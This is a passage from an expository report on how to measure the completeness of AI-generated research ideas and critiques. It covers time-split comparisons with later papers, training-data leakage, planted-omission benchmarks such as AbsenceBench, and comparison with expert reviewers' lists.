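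The maintainers' list is also incomplete because it leaves out bugs nobody had fixed yet, and Paina and colleagues rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand. Low recall on this list therefore means that the models missed many bugs people chose to fix, but it doesn't mean that they missed four fifths of all bugs.

### Ideas have no rejected pile

Chang and Zhang's conference has a list of all 1,000 submissions, including the 800 that nobody nominated, but there is no list of research ideas that nobody has proposed. The lack of such a list affects the four kinds of evidence differently.

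Agreement is no more informative for ideas than for submissions, and acceptance is less informative. The minimum recall of 13 percent depended on knowing that at most 800 papers could be missing. Missing ideas have no such limit, so the minimum falls to just above zero, as it did for the eight checked considerations in the chatbot test.

The bound from overlap does carry over, because it uses only the ideas that the systems found. If two systems each raise 30 sound considerations that the other misses, and they share only 6, then at least 150 more exist, provided that one system's finding an idea doesn't make the other less likely to find it. But, like the estimates from repeated sampling, the bound is sensitive to how people sort the ideas. If a reader fails to match three of the six shared ideas because the systems worded them differently, each system appears to have 33 ideas that the other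 missed, with only three shared. The minimum then rises from 150 to 363.

The audit can't be used here, because nobody can draw a random sample of unproposed ideas. The team would instead need considerations from a source that doesn't depend on what the systems have already raised. For example, trial specialists who haven't seen the systems' lists could write down 50 sound considerations. If the systems had raised 40 of them, their recall would be about 80 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 66 to 90 percent if those 50 are like a random sample. This recall is relative to what such specialists think of, so it measures human-relative completeness.

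The team could also sample steps from the trial's written plan instead of ideas. Suppose the plan has 40 steps, from recruiting patients to calculating the average. The team picks ten at random, and a specialist checks each one closely for problems that the systems missed. If she finds none, the team can be 95 percent confident that at most nine of the 40 steps contain a problem she would have found. This resembles the financial auditor's use of shipping documents, because the plan lists every step whether or not anyone has raised a concern about it. It wouldn't cover problems that belong to no step, such as a flaw in the reason for running the trial.

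Both substitutes still depend on the specialists, who learned from many of the same textbooks and papers as the models, so they are more likely to think of points the systems have already raised. If so, the estimated recall will be too high, for the same reason that ordinary capture-recapture overestimates it.

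## How do generated ideas compare with what researchers went on to do?

Later research is another source of considerations that doesn't depend on a system's own list. If a system had read a field's papers up to the end of 2025, how many of the ideas that researchers published in 2026 would it have come up with? In a *time-split test*, evaluators give a system only the literature up to a date and compare its ideas with what came out afterwards. The test has five steps:

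1. Choose a field and a cut-off date, and collect the papers published up to that date.
2. Have the system generate ideas, and let it search only those papers.
3. Collect the papers that came out after the cut-off, either by waiting for them or by choosing a past date and holding back what followed.
4. Decide which ideas match which papers.
5. Count the matches in both directions.

If G is the set of generated ideas and P is the set of later papers, the two directions are:

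share of ideas matched = (ideas in G that match a paper in P) / |G|

share of papers covered = (papers in P that match an idea in G) / |P|

Suppose a system writes ten ideas and eight of them each match at least one later paper. The share of ideas matched is 80 percent. But if the field published 200 papers and those eight ideas match only 12 of them, the share of papers covered is 6 percent. The second share resembles recall, with P, the set of later papers, in place of S, the unknown set of all sound and relevant ideas. Evaluators can count P, which makes the test possible, but P and S can differ greatly.

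Paina and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared AI bug reports with the bugs that maintainers later fixed, though research ideas are harder to match than bugs.

### More than 90,000 proposals

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a time-split test with more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models. The proposals covered four fields, which were machine learning systems (running AI models efficiently), code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each field, they collected between 30,264 and 94,674 papers from before 2026. They also collected 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 across the four fields.

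Each run of a model produced one proposal. The model had at most 20 steps to search the frozen collection, read abstracts and revise its draft, and it could cite only papers from that collection. Zhong and colleagues used four set-ups, giving the model either a bare definition of the field, one assigned topic, a list of the most common tasks and methods of 2025, or an assigned topic plus proposals from earlier runs. They collected 300 proposals for each combination of model, field and set-up, and many more in a later test of larger groups.

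A language model summarised every abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, software picked the five proposals with the most similar titles and abstracts. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged under each heading whether each proposal was substantially the same as the paper. A heading counts as covered if at least one of the five proposals matches the paper on it.

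One of the 2026 papers concerns language models built from many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given word. A small device can hold only some experts in fast memory and loses time fetching the others. The paper's solution was to retrain the part of the model that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem without changing the model. It would use the topic of the user's request to predict which experts to fetch early. This proposal covered the paper's problem and motivation but not its approach or plan. Another proposal by the same AI model suggested retraining the part that chooses experts, and covered all four.

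Agreement on an approach is rarer than agreement on a problem, so it counts for more. If p is the share of a field's 2026 papers that agree under a heading with at least one of their five most similar fellow papers, the heading's weight is −log₂ p. In machine learning systems, this gives:

| Heading | 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.8 |
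| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.2 |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.6 |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.8 |

With only the first of the two proposals about experts, the paper would score 3.0 out of 11.4, or about 26 percent.

Zhong and colleagues calculated a human level by scoring the 2026 papers against one another in the same way. Multiplying each share in the table by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 11.4 gives about 13 percent. The published figure is 13.6 percent because it also includes the type of contribution, which has little weight because most papers share it. In the other three fields, the human level ranges from 10.5 to 13.9 percent. The level is low because approaches and plans have most of the weight, and researchers working on the same problem usually try different solutions. Even a system that was just like another group of researchers would therefore score far below 100 percent.

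### What the models matched

On average, the models reached 18 percent of the human level on ideas, scoring about 2 percent where human papers scored about 12 percent. They reached 26 percent of the human level on citations, measured by how much their reference lists overlapped with those of the later papers. No combination of model, field and set-up reached half the human level on either measure.

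Zhong and colleagues published the results under each heading for two of the models. The table gives the percentage of 2026 papers covered, averaged over the four fields and, for the models, also over the four set-ups.

| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3 | 35.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

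Both models covered far more problems and motivations than approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail at turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. But human papers also agree with one another much more often on problems than on approaches. Llama reached roughly a quarter to a third of the human level of agreement in every category. DeepSeek's results fit the conclusion better, falling from 8 percent of the human level on problems to 5 percent on approaches and 1 percent on plans.

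Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they labelled the tasks and methods in DeepSeek's proposals on automated research. In DeepSeek's best set-up, the proposals missed only 6 percent of all the task labels on the 2026 papers and 9 percent of the method labels, but 50 percent of the combinations of a task with a method. DeepSeek used most of the field's tasks and methods but often combined them differently from how researchers did.

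Generating more proposals didn't help much. For two models, Zhong and colleagues enlarged the groups from 300 proposals to the number of 2026 papers in the field, which was 3.8 to 17 times more. Coverage rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. Repeated sampling alone would show only that these models were running out of new ideas. Comparing the proposals with the 2026 papers also shows that people had ideas the models were still not producing, as one would expect if some of the omissions were systematic.

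Some of those omissions seem to be in the types of contribution proposed. In every field and set-up, at least 99 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were for new methods. It almost never proposed a theoretical result, an analysis of existing systems, or an argument that the field should think about something differently. This may be partly because the instructions were to propose a concrete, falsifiable idea with a method and an implementation plan.

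The comparison behind the figure "18 percent of the human level" favors the human papers, so it doesn't show that the models were 18 percent as good as researchers working under the same conditions. Researchers who published in 2026 could read other work from that year, and research groups often publish several related papers. Both raise the agreement between human papers. Each human paper also had between 1,135 and 5,187 others to match, whereas most groups of proposals had 300, though the test with larger groups suggests that size explains only a small part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, human researchers would write proposals from the same frozen collection.

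The automatic judge adds uncertainty too. Three people checked it on 40 pairs, and their majority verdict agreed with the judge's on 87.5 percent of pairs for problems and approaches, but only 70 percent for motivations and 72.5 percent for plans. Nearly all real pairs differ in approach, so a judge that wrongly rejected even 2 pairs in every 100 could miss matches for up to 10 percent of the papers. The same error would also lower the human level, so its effect on the ratio is unclear.

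The six models are mostly small or inexpensive versions, and the strongest current systems might do better. Among the six, though, newer models didn't match more ideas than older ones.

### The proposals that matched nothing

A proposal that matches no later paper may be a bad idea, or a good one that nobody has pursued yet. To find out which was more common, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half of each group had a match on the other side, in some cases only on the problem. Each document received two reviews. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

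| | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a match | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| AI proposals without a match | 38 | 61 | 47 |
| Human papers with a match | 50 | 74 | 69 |
| Human papers without a match | 49 | 76 | 72 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is fairly thin. There were only 48 unmatched proposals, and their overall rating was almost the same as that of the matched ones. The larger differences are between proposals and human papers, and these have other possible explanations. Reviewers saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked, which would raise its score for expected success. Reviewers also labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so prejudice against AI work could have lowered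 the proposals' scores.

An average also can't rule out a few excellent ideas. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal 75 for overall quality and mistook it for a human paper.

The scores of the human papers are more informative about completeness. Papers that no proposal matched were rated about as highly as papers that a proposal did match, so the models weren't just leaving out the field's weaker ideas.

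### Why other tests report 49 or 81 percent

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) compared 200 AI-generated ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the 30 months after its cut-off of June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the ideas, half as part of a system that searched the earlier literature and half from only the name of a topic. Of the ideas from the searching system, 81 percent matched at least one later paper, compared with 42 percent of the others.

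These figures are the share of ideas that matched at least one paper, not the share of papers matched. The searching system's ideas had nine matches each on average, so all 100 together matched at most about 900 papers, or 3 percent of the collection. The 81 percent also depends on Jiang's threshold for a match. He used software that scores how similar two texts are, and counted scores of 0.96 or above as matches. Scores for AI research mostly fell between 0.91 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea from either source would have matched a paper.

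Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026), in *Sci-Reasoning*, did measure the share of papers covered, but they gave the models much more help. For each of 77 papers selected for talks at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, they gave four models the few earlier papers that led most directly to it and asked each model for ten ideas. GPT-5.2 then judged whether any of the ten had substantially the same core direction as the real paper. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded for 38 of the 77 papers (49.35 percent), and the worst succeeded for 30 percent.

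Choosing the earlier papers required knowing the finished one. A researcher who is told which few papers to combine has been given a large part of the idea, and nobody starting a real project gets that hint. Making ten attempts per paper also raises the success rate. If every idea had the same independent chance of success, a 49 percent chance that at least one of ten succeeds would correspond to less than 7 percent for each.

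In *GIScholarBench*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots for eight to ten research directions that could follow from each of 335 papers in geographic information science. They sorted these directions, and the later papers that cited each original paper, into 20 broad topics by vocabulary. Topic coverage was 0.22 for the later papers, 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 0.09 for Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.3.

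The 0.22 is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, the score is the share of later topics that a set of ideas covers, so the later papers should score 1 when compared with themselves. A separate measure of concentration, which equals 1 when every direction falls into the same topic, is easier to interpret. It was about 0.87 for Gemini and ChatGPT, 0.70 for Claude and 0.64 for the later papers. The chatbots' individual suggestions weren't factually wrong, but the lists included no warning about what might be missing.

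| | What the figure counts | What the system received | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Headings of later papers covered, weighted by rarity | The field's earlier literature | The same problem, approach and so on | About 2% (human level about 12%) |
| Jiang | Ideas that match a later paper | A starting paper and earlier literature | Text similarity of 0.96 or more | 81% |
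| Liu and colleagues | Papers matched by one of ten ideas | The paper's own main sources | The same core direction | 49% |
| Li and colleagues | Broad topics of later papers covered | One earlier paper | Shared vocabulary | 9–12% (later papers 22%) |

The same system could score very differently on these tests. One that kept proposing a few fashionable projects could match later papers with nearly every idea while covering only a tiny part of the field's later work. Anyone who claims that AI systems "anticipate half of future research" therefore needs to specify whether that means half of the generated ideas or half of the later papers, how close a match had to be, and what hints the system received.

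### When the model has read the answers

Even if a system's search tool can't find later papers, its training data may include them. The system may then repeat their ideas instead of arriving at them itself, a problem called training-data leakage.

Jiang's test is open to this problem. The model's knowledge ran to December 2023, six months into the test period. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but a margin would only help if the model's knowledge ended before the test period began. One success he reports is an idea about adapters for image generation that matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so the model could have been trained on it. Leakage is less likely to explain the difference between 81 and 42 percent, because both sets of ideas came from the same model.

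*GIScholarBench* used the ordinary web versions of its chatbots, so nothing prevented them from accessing later papers. In *Sci-Reasoning*, the risk that a model's training data included the later papers depends on when its training ended, since many NeurIPS papers circulate as preprints months before the conference.

Zhong and colleagues examined leakage more carefully. Four of their six models came out between July and September 2026 and may have been trained on some of the 2026 papers. The other two, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished training too early for that. The older two scored 3.10 percent on idea matching, while the newer four averaged 1.68 percent.

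The two groups differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one model is more convincing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data ended in March 2026, so it could have included the papers from January to March but not those from April onwards. Relative to the human level for each period, the model did better on the earlier papers in nine out of 16 combinations of field and set-up, about what chance would produce. If the model was trained on those papers, this didn't noticeably help it propose their ideas.

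Leakage usually raises scores, so it casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. If it affected the low scores in *IdeaTaste*, it probably made them too high. Anyone using a high score to show that a system's ideas are nearly complete would first have to rule out leakage.

The surest way to compare generated ideas with what researchers go on to do is to wait for the later papers. Zhong and colleagues plan to do this by scoring proposals written now against papers that come out later. The results would arrive too late for a team deciding this month whether to rely on a particular list of ideas. They could still give the system a track record, which would be useful if it keeps leaving out similar things.

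### What a field publishes and what matters

Even without leakage, later papers record what researchers chose to pursue, which depends on funding, fashion and available data. Zhong and colleagues say explicitly that how closely ideas match doesn't show how good the research is. In their results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals an overall score of 22.5, against 36 to 47 for the other models. One possible reason is that the automatic judge's instructions were to ignore differences in detail, which could make it easier for vague proposals to match.

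A system can therefore raise its score by conforming. Among the ideas from Jiang's searching system, those that a language model rated as more novel tended to score lower against later research (correlation −0.29). Jiang takes this as a sign that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. The same correlation could also appear if some of the novel ideas were ahead of the field, because his test gives zero to a good idea that nobody pursued within 30 months. He acknowledges this bias towards conformity.

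Counting papers also favours popular subjects over important ones. Suppose researchers follow up the blood pressure trial with 19 papers on older patients or longer treatment, and one on the patients who quit. A system that suggested only the first two subjects would cover 95 percent of the papers but miss the one that overturns the result.

If nobody had access to the trial's records, that last paper might never appear. The system would then score 100 percent, and a rival system whose ideas included the quitters would get no credit for including them.

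Objections like this one are especially likely to be missing from the published record. Liu and colleagues point out that published papers may leave out failed experiments and abandoned hypotheses. When a researcher notices a fatal flaw in her plan, she usually drops the plan without publishing the flaw. The tests in this section also have systems propose new projects rather than raise objections, so they provide little evidence about whether a system would notice that a filter had produced all of a chatbot's refusals.

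The later papers are also becoming less independent of AI. Zhong and colleagues note that people wrote some of the 2026 papers with help from language models. If researchers increasingly take their ideas from these systems, AI proposals will match published work more closely even if the systems get no better, and anything the systems leave out will more often be missing from the papers too.

Time-split tests mainly measure human-relative completeness, and they set a high standard because they compare a system with everything a research community published over months or years. The *IdeaTaste* results are good evidence that groups of several hundred proposals from these six models leave out much of what such a community does. They are weaker evidence that a single human expert, given the same frozen papers and number of attempts, would do better.

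The tests provide less evidence about completeness relative to the model's knowledge, because each run submits only one proposal and the model may have been able to produce others. If Gemini was trained on the early 2026 papers, its failure to propose more of their ideas counts against it on this standard only if it had learned those ideas well enough to use them.

Comparing generated ideas with later papers can disprove absolute completeness but can't prove it. With thousands of later papers to choose from, evaluators will usually find an important idea that the system missed, and one is enough to show that its ideas were incomplete. A perfect score would show only that the system had raised everything researchers published before the evaluators stopped collecting papers.

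## Does the system find omissions that were planted or already known?

A team can test the system without waiting for later papers. It takes a sound analysis, removes a consideration or inserts a flaw, and asks the system what is missing. With such a *planted omission*, the team knows exactly what the system should find.

Suppose a careful report on the blood pressure trial explains that fifty patients quit and corrects the average to account for them. A tester deletes both the explanation and the correction, then gives the altered report to the system. If the system doesn't mention the patients who quit, the tester knows it missed something important, even though nobody has a full list of the trial's problems.

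*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) applies this method to published work. The researchers collected 500 experimental papers on language processing and had GPT-4o alter selected sections. For instance, it removed relevant details or replaced a dataset. A short description of each new flaw serves as the answer key.

### Estimating the missed gaps

Planted gaps can also help estimate how many genuine gaps the system missed. The seeding estimate is:

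genuine gaps in total ≈ genuine gaps found × (planted gaps in total / planted gaps found)

Suppose a tester plants 20 gaps in a long safety assessment. The system finds 15 of them, along with 30 genuine gaps that experts confirm. If it finds genuine gaps at the same 75 percent rate, there are about 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them, and it missed about 10. This is a form of capture-recapture in which the planted gaps correspond to the marked animals.

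Planting 20 gaps gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the system finds 15 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent, and the number of genuine gaps it missed could be between 3 and 29.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if planted gaps are easier to find than genuine ones. In every row below, the system finds 15 of the 20 planted gaps and 30 genuine ones, so the tester estimates that it missed 10 genuine gaps.

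| Share of genuine gaps that the system finds | Genuine gaps that exist | Genuine gaps missed | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 10 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| 5% | 600 | 570 | 10 |

Planted gaps are probably easier to find than naturally occurring ones. A tester can plant only omissions she has thought of, and she will tend to choose ones with a clear right answer. Her edits may also leave clues, such as a sentence that refers to a paragraph she removed.

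*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites two studies that fit this expectation. In one, language models found the flaws planted in statistical analyses almost every time. In the other, no model found more than 21.1 percent of the serious errors in real manuscripts. The studies used different material, so planting may explain only part of the difference. But suppose a system found 95 percent of planted flaws and 21 percent of real ones. If there were 100 real flaws, it would find 21, and a team that assumed the 95 percent rate applied to them would estimate a total of only 22.

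Software engineers have long tested their tools with planted bugs. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, cites a 2014 study in which finding planted bugs correlated with finding real ones. A similar correlation for research gaps would support using planted gaps to compare two systems. The seeding estimate depends on a much stronger condition, that a system finds planted and real gaps at the same rate.

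### Noticing deleted text

The simplest planted omission is a deleted line. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by showing them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, then asking which lines were gone. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions.

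Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2 percent. It scored 87.3 percent on poems, 95.4 percent on numbers and 30.9 percent on code changes. When they inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested this way scored close to 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code changes.

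They suggest that this difference arises because a model's attention mechanism gives weight to particular pieces of its input, and a deleted line leaves no piece to give weight to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, and the other two models they tested improved even more. The result fits their explanation, but the markers also showed the models where the gaps were and how many there were.

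The project's own page, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, also ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a collection of benchmark results, lists a higher score from May 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, averaged 81.1 percent as part of a pipeline labelled "PDF→code", with nearly perfect scores on poems and numbers but only 44.7 percent on code changes. Because the model is older, the improvement seems to come from a better method, and we can't infer from it how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

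A reviewer rarely has an intact copy to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic case. One AI system writes a doctor's note from the transcript of a consultation, and a second, the judge, checks the note against the transcript. They built 500 pairs of notes. In 298, one version lacked a fact that the other included, and in the remaining 202, one version contained an added or altered fact.

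Fox and colleagues measured how often each of eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact one. The rate was 79 to 94 percent for added or altered facts but only 50 to 63 percent for omissions, where guessing would give 50. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't make the judges usable on single notes. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as plain errors.

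The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of complete notes. Another caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent.

The study also showed that realistic omissions are hard to plant. Real notes repeat facts, and when Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of one, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Tests built only from clean deletions therefore exclude many omissions that occur in practice. They may also be too easy, because neither improved method could handle a fact that was missing from its proper place but mentioned under another heading.

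### Checking code, results and data

Dong measured how many flaws an AI auditor finds when it reads the same work several times. The main auditor was an OpenAI model, and most of the work came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company. Some flaws were planted, but those in the code were Haiku's own mistakes, which hidden tests revealed.

| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
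|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, three model families together | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, whole problem given as the task | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, one step given as the task | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific results, consistent errors only | 4 | 92% | 16% |
| Scientific data | 4 | 46.4% | 2.9% |

On general code, the auditor flagged 10.7 percent of the faulty programs in a single reading. Seven more readings nearly tripled that share, and the eighth reading still added about two percentage points. Pooling three families of models raised the share further but more than doubled the flags on correct programs. After 40 readings by six sets of models, 32 of the 110 faulty programs were still unflagged.

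Dong counted a faulty program as caught if the auditor raised any serious objection to it, so a flag doesn't always mean that the auditor found the flaw. If irrelevant objections are as common on faulty programs as on correct ones, and occur independently of real detections, then eight readings found about 17 percent of the flaws and the 20 pooled readings found about 19 percent. This correction is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain from pooling could come from additional irrelevant objections.

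The two rows on scientific code cover the same programs, each meant to carry out only one step of a research problem. In the first version, the auditor received the whole problem as its task, so it flagged some correct programs for not solving all of it. Giving it only the relevant step nearly halved the flags on correct programs, but also reduced the flags on faulty ones.

Dong's study of scientific results shows most clearly how a seeding estimate can go wrong. Dong planted two kinds of error in short reports. In 49 reports, the numbers disagreed with the underlying files, while in 25 the same wrong number appeared everywhere. A conventional program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. A tester who had planted only disagreements would have measured a 100 percent detection rate and estimated that the program missed nothing.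 An AI auditor caught 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the result from the code.

In the data study, the AI auditor caught 65 of the 140 faulty tables, a checking program written from the data's documentation caught 92, and together they caught 112. The auditor's misses were systematic. It caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled one column's values. A team that plants several types of gap should therefore calculate a detection rate for each type, although these rates don't show how well the system detects types the team didn't plant.

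An AI agent ran these studies under Dong's direction, and AI models made all the ratings, so the raters could miss the same things the auditor misses. The results from hidden tests and planted errors don't depend on such ratings.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The answer key can be wrong even when the flaws were planted. In Dong's study of results, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be clean. Eight of those objections were right, because Dong's set-up had introduced unintended errors. Counting them as false alarms would have understated the auditor's accuracy.

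The code tests had a related problem. Two AI raters examined the 32 faulty programs that no model had flagged and judged that for 25 of them, the hidden tests required something the instructions had never specified. If the raters were right, a careful reader of the instructions couldn't have known those programs were wrong, so the measured recall was partly a result of how the tests were written.

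Xue found a similar mistake in his own work on auditing automated traders. In one example, a rule limits any single holding to 35 percent of the portfolio, but the record shows that 56 percent was approved, with no explanation. Xue created a second version by changing the requested amount from 56 to 28 percent. That edit broke another rule, because the approved amount now differed from the request without any record of who changed it or why. In an earlier set of such tasks, the answer key listed only one of the two violations, so a model that reported the other was penalized for a correct finding.

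The instructions for those earlier tasks also revealed how many problems to expect. Some said that exactly one record had been tampered with, and others that exactly one step contained a single defect. On tasks with two real violations, the models reported exactly one of the two in 62 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. Xue couldn't tell whether the hint caused this, but the hint makes the test unlike ordinary research, where a reviewer doesn't know how many problems there are and has to decide when to stop looking.

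Xue therefore wrote 300 new tasks, consisting of 100 cases with zero, one and two violations each. The instructions now said that there might be none, one or several. He tested two models:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported both violations, out of 100 tasks with two | 78 | 23 |
| Reported both and nothing else | 21 | 7 |
| Reported a violation, out of 100 tasks with none | 98 | 45 |

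DeepSeek looks far more thorough in the first row because it reported problems in almost every case, including 98 of the 100 flawless ones. A test with only flawed cases would not have revealed these false alarms.

The models were also usually less likely to report a given violation when a second one was present. Xue tested the two models on three sets of cases, and recall of the original violation fell in five of the six comparisons. The median fall was about 27 percentage points, although only three of the falls were clear enough to rule out chance. A tester who plants one gap in each document may therefore overestimate how well the system finds gaps in documents that have several.

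### Flaws that people have already listed

Planted gaps are artificial, so a team can instead use real flaws that people have already found. Published papers often come with two lists of such flaws: the limitations their authors admit and the criticisms reviewers make.

Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, combined both lists for 2,700 papers from the NeurIPS conference, averaging 19 limitations per paper. They removed from each paper the limitations its authors had stated, then asked language models to find its weaknesses. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, covered 49.4 percent of the listed limitations alone. Coverage rose to 64.9 percent when they divided the work between several copies of the model with different roles and supplied related papers. Those included later papers that cited the original and may have described its weaknesses,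 which a team reviewing new work wouldn't have.

The scores also depend heavily on how an AI judge matches the two lists. Another small model, Llama 3 8B, covered 62.0 percent of the listed limitations when the judge compared limitations one pair at a time, but 20.6 percent when the judge compared the whole lists at once.

Al Azher and colleagues also had Llama revise the limitations it had written after feedback from an AI judge. The share of its limitations that matched the list rose from 36.6 to 44.8 percent, but the share of the list that they covered fell from 66.5 to 53.8 percent. The researchers think the feedback led the model to polish its existing points at the expense of new ones. A system asked to improve its list of objections could lose some of them in the same way.

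Al Azher and colleagues warn that a generated limitation may be correct even if it matches nothing on the list. Jin (2026) found evidence of this in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, a study of 48 papers on AI safety and alignment. Between 42 and 83 percent of the concerns that AI reviewers raised about accepted papers didn't match any official concern, and a separate check of 200 unmatched concerns suggested that many were legitimate points the human reviewers had left out.

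Jin's study is especially useful because it records which concerns mattered most. Of the 670 concerns in the official reviews, 79 were serious enough to block publication. Jin tested four AI review systems in six configurations. On rejected papers, the configurations found 17 to 44 percent of all official concerns and 22 to 68 percent of the blocking ones. The best configuration, a single set of instructions given to Claude Opus, found important concerns more often than minor ones but missed about a third of the blocking ones.

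A system could reach the correct verdict on a paper even if its review left out important problems. Three of the systems correctly recommended rejecting the same paper. One found all three blocking problems with the paper's content, while another found none and objected only to the notation.

The systems were also poor at judging how serious their concerns were. In most configurations, they treated 25 to 55 percent of their concerns about accepted papers as reasons for rejection, while the person who made the official decision treated none of the reviewers' concerns that way. When a system marks so many concerns as fatal, readers can easily overlook the serious ones.

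Testing a system against a list of flaws that a few authors and reviewers noticed measures its completeness only relative to those people. These flaws are more natural than planted ones, but if a system finds 68 percent of them, its detection rate for flaws that every reviewer missed could be much lower.

### Finding a gap and thinking of a new one

These tests differ in how much the system has to work out for itself. In *AbsenceBench*, the model has the missing line and only has to compare two texts to find it. Fox and colleagues' judges also had the missing fact, in the transcript, but had to work out that it belonged in the note. Jin's reviewers received only a paper and had to think of the objection themselves, although other reviewers had already thought of it.

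The same gap can be easy or hard to find depending on the clues the tester leaves. In the blood pressure trial, she could keep the sentence saying that fifty patients quit and delete only the warning about how that affects the average. The system would then have to apply a well-known rule to a stated fact. She could instead delete the sentence but leave a table showing that 200 patients started and 150 finished. The system would then have to notice the mismatch and look for an explanation. Or she could remove every figure that reveals the difference, so that the system would have to consider whether the average included everyone who started the trial without any clue from the report.

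Xue's results suggest that clues matter a great deal. When he named the rule to check in his earlier set of two-violation tasks, DeepSeek's recall of violations of that rule rose from 30 to 83 percent, and GLM-5's rose from 32 to 93 percent. He didn't report how many false findings came with the increase, so some of it may reflect the models reporting that violation more readily. Still, the models could often find the problem once they were told what to look for. If completeness is judged relative to the model's knowledge, many of their omissions were failures to apply knowledge they could use.

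Fox and colleagues' method of listing facts first similarly replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many smaller ones, such as "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" A system can write those questions because the transcript contains the facts. For a research problem, it would first have to generate the considerations, and the questions would leave out any it missed.

Success at finding deleted text is therefore weak evidence that a system can come up with a new consideration. A system that compares two documents perfectly might still fail to raise the possibility that an experiment measured diffusion instead of reabsorption. Fu and colleagues say that solving *AbsenceBench* wouldn't show that a model handles omissions well, because the test leaves out subtler cases such as missing evidence or missing steps in an argument.

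Failure at the simpler task makes a system's assurance that nothing is missing less credible. If it replies "looks good" to a report from which somebody has just removed the patients who quit, the team has a concrete reason to distrust the same reply about its own report. The failure doesn't prove that the system lacks original ideas, because comparing long documents line by line and inventing an objection are different skills, and a model could be bad at the first and good at the second.

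## Can experts or opposing AI critics expose what was left out?

Planted omissions cover only what a tester has already thought of, but experts who work through the real problem themselves may raise considerations that both the tester and the system missed. If an important point is on the experts' list but not on the system's, the team has found an omission without a full list of everything that matters.

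### Comparing two independent lists

Suppose the chatbot company asks three outside specialists what could make its safety test misleading. A sound comparison with the AI system's list has four steps:

1. The specialists and the system receive the same description of the test, and the specialists write their list before seeing the system's.
2. Someone rewrites both lists in the same plain style, merges duplicates and removes any sign of where each item came from.
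3. Other experts, who wrote neither list, judge whether each item is sound and how far it would change the conclusion.
4. The team restores the labels and counts the important items that only one side raised.

The rewriting matters because people often recognise AI-written text, as Zhong and colleagues' reviewers did. Suppose the judges find 20 important considerations:

| Who raised it | Important considerations |
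|---|---|
| Both | 6 |
| Only the system | 9 |
| Only the specialists | 5 |

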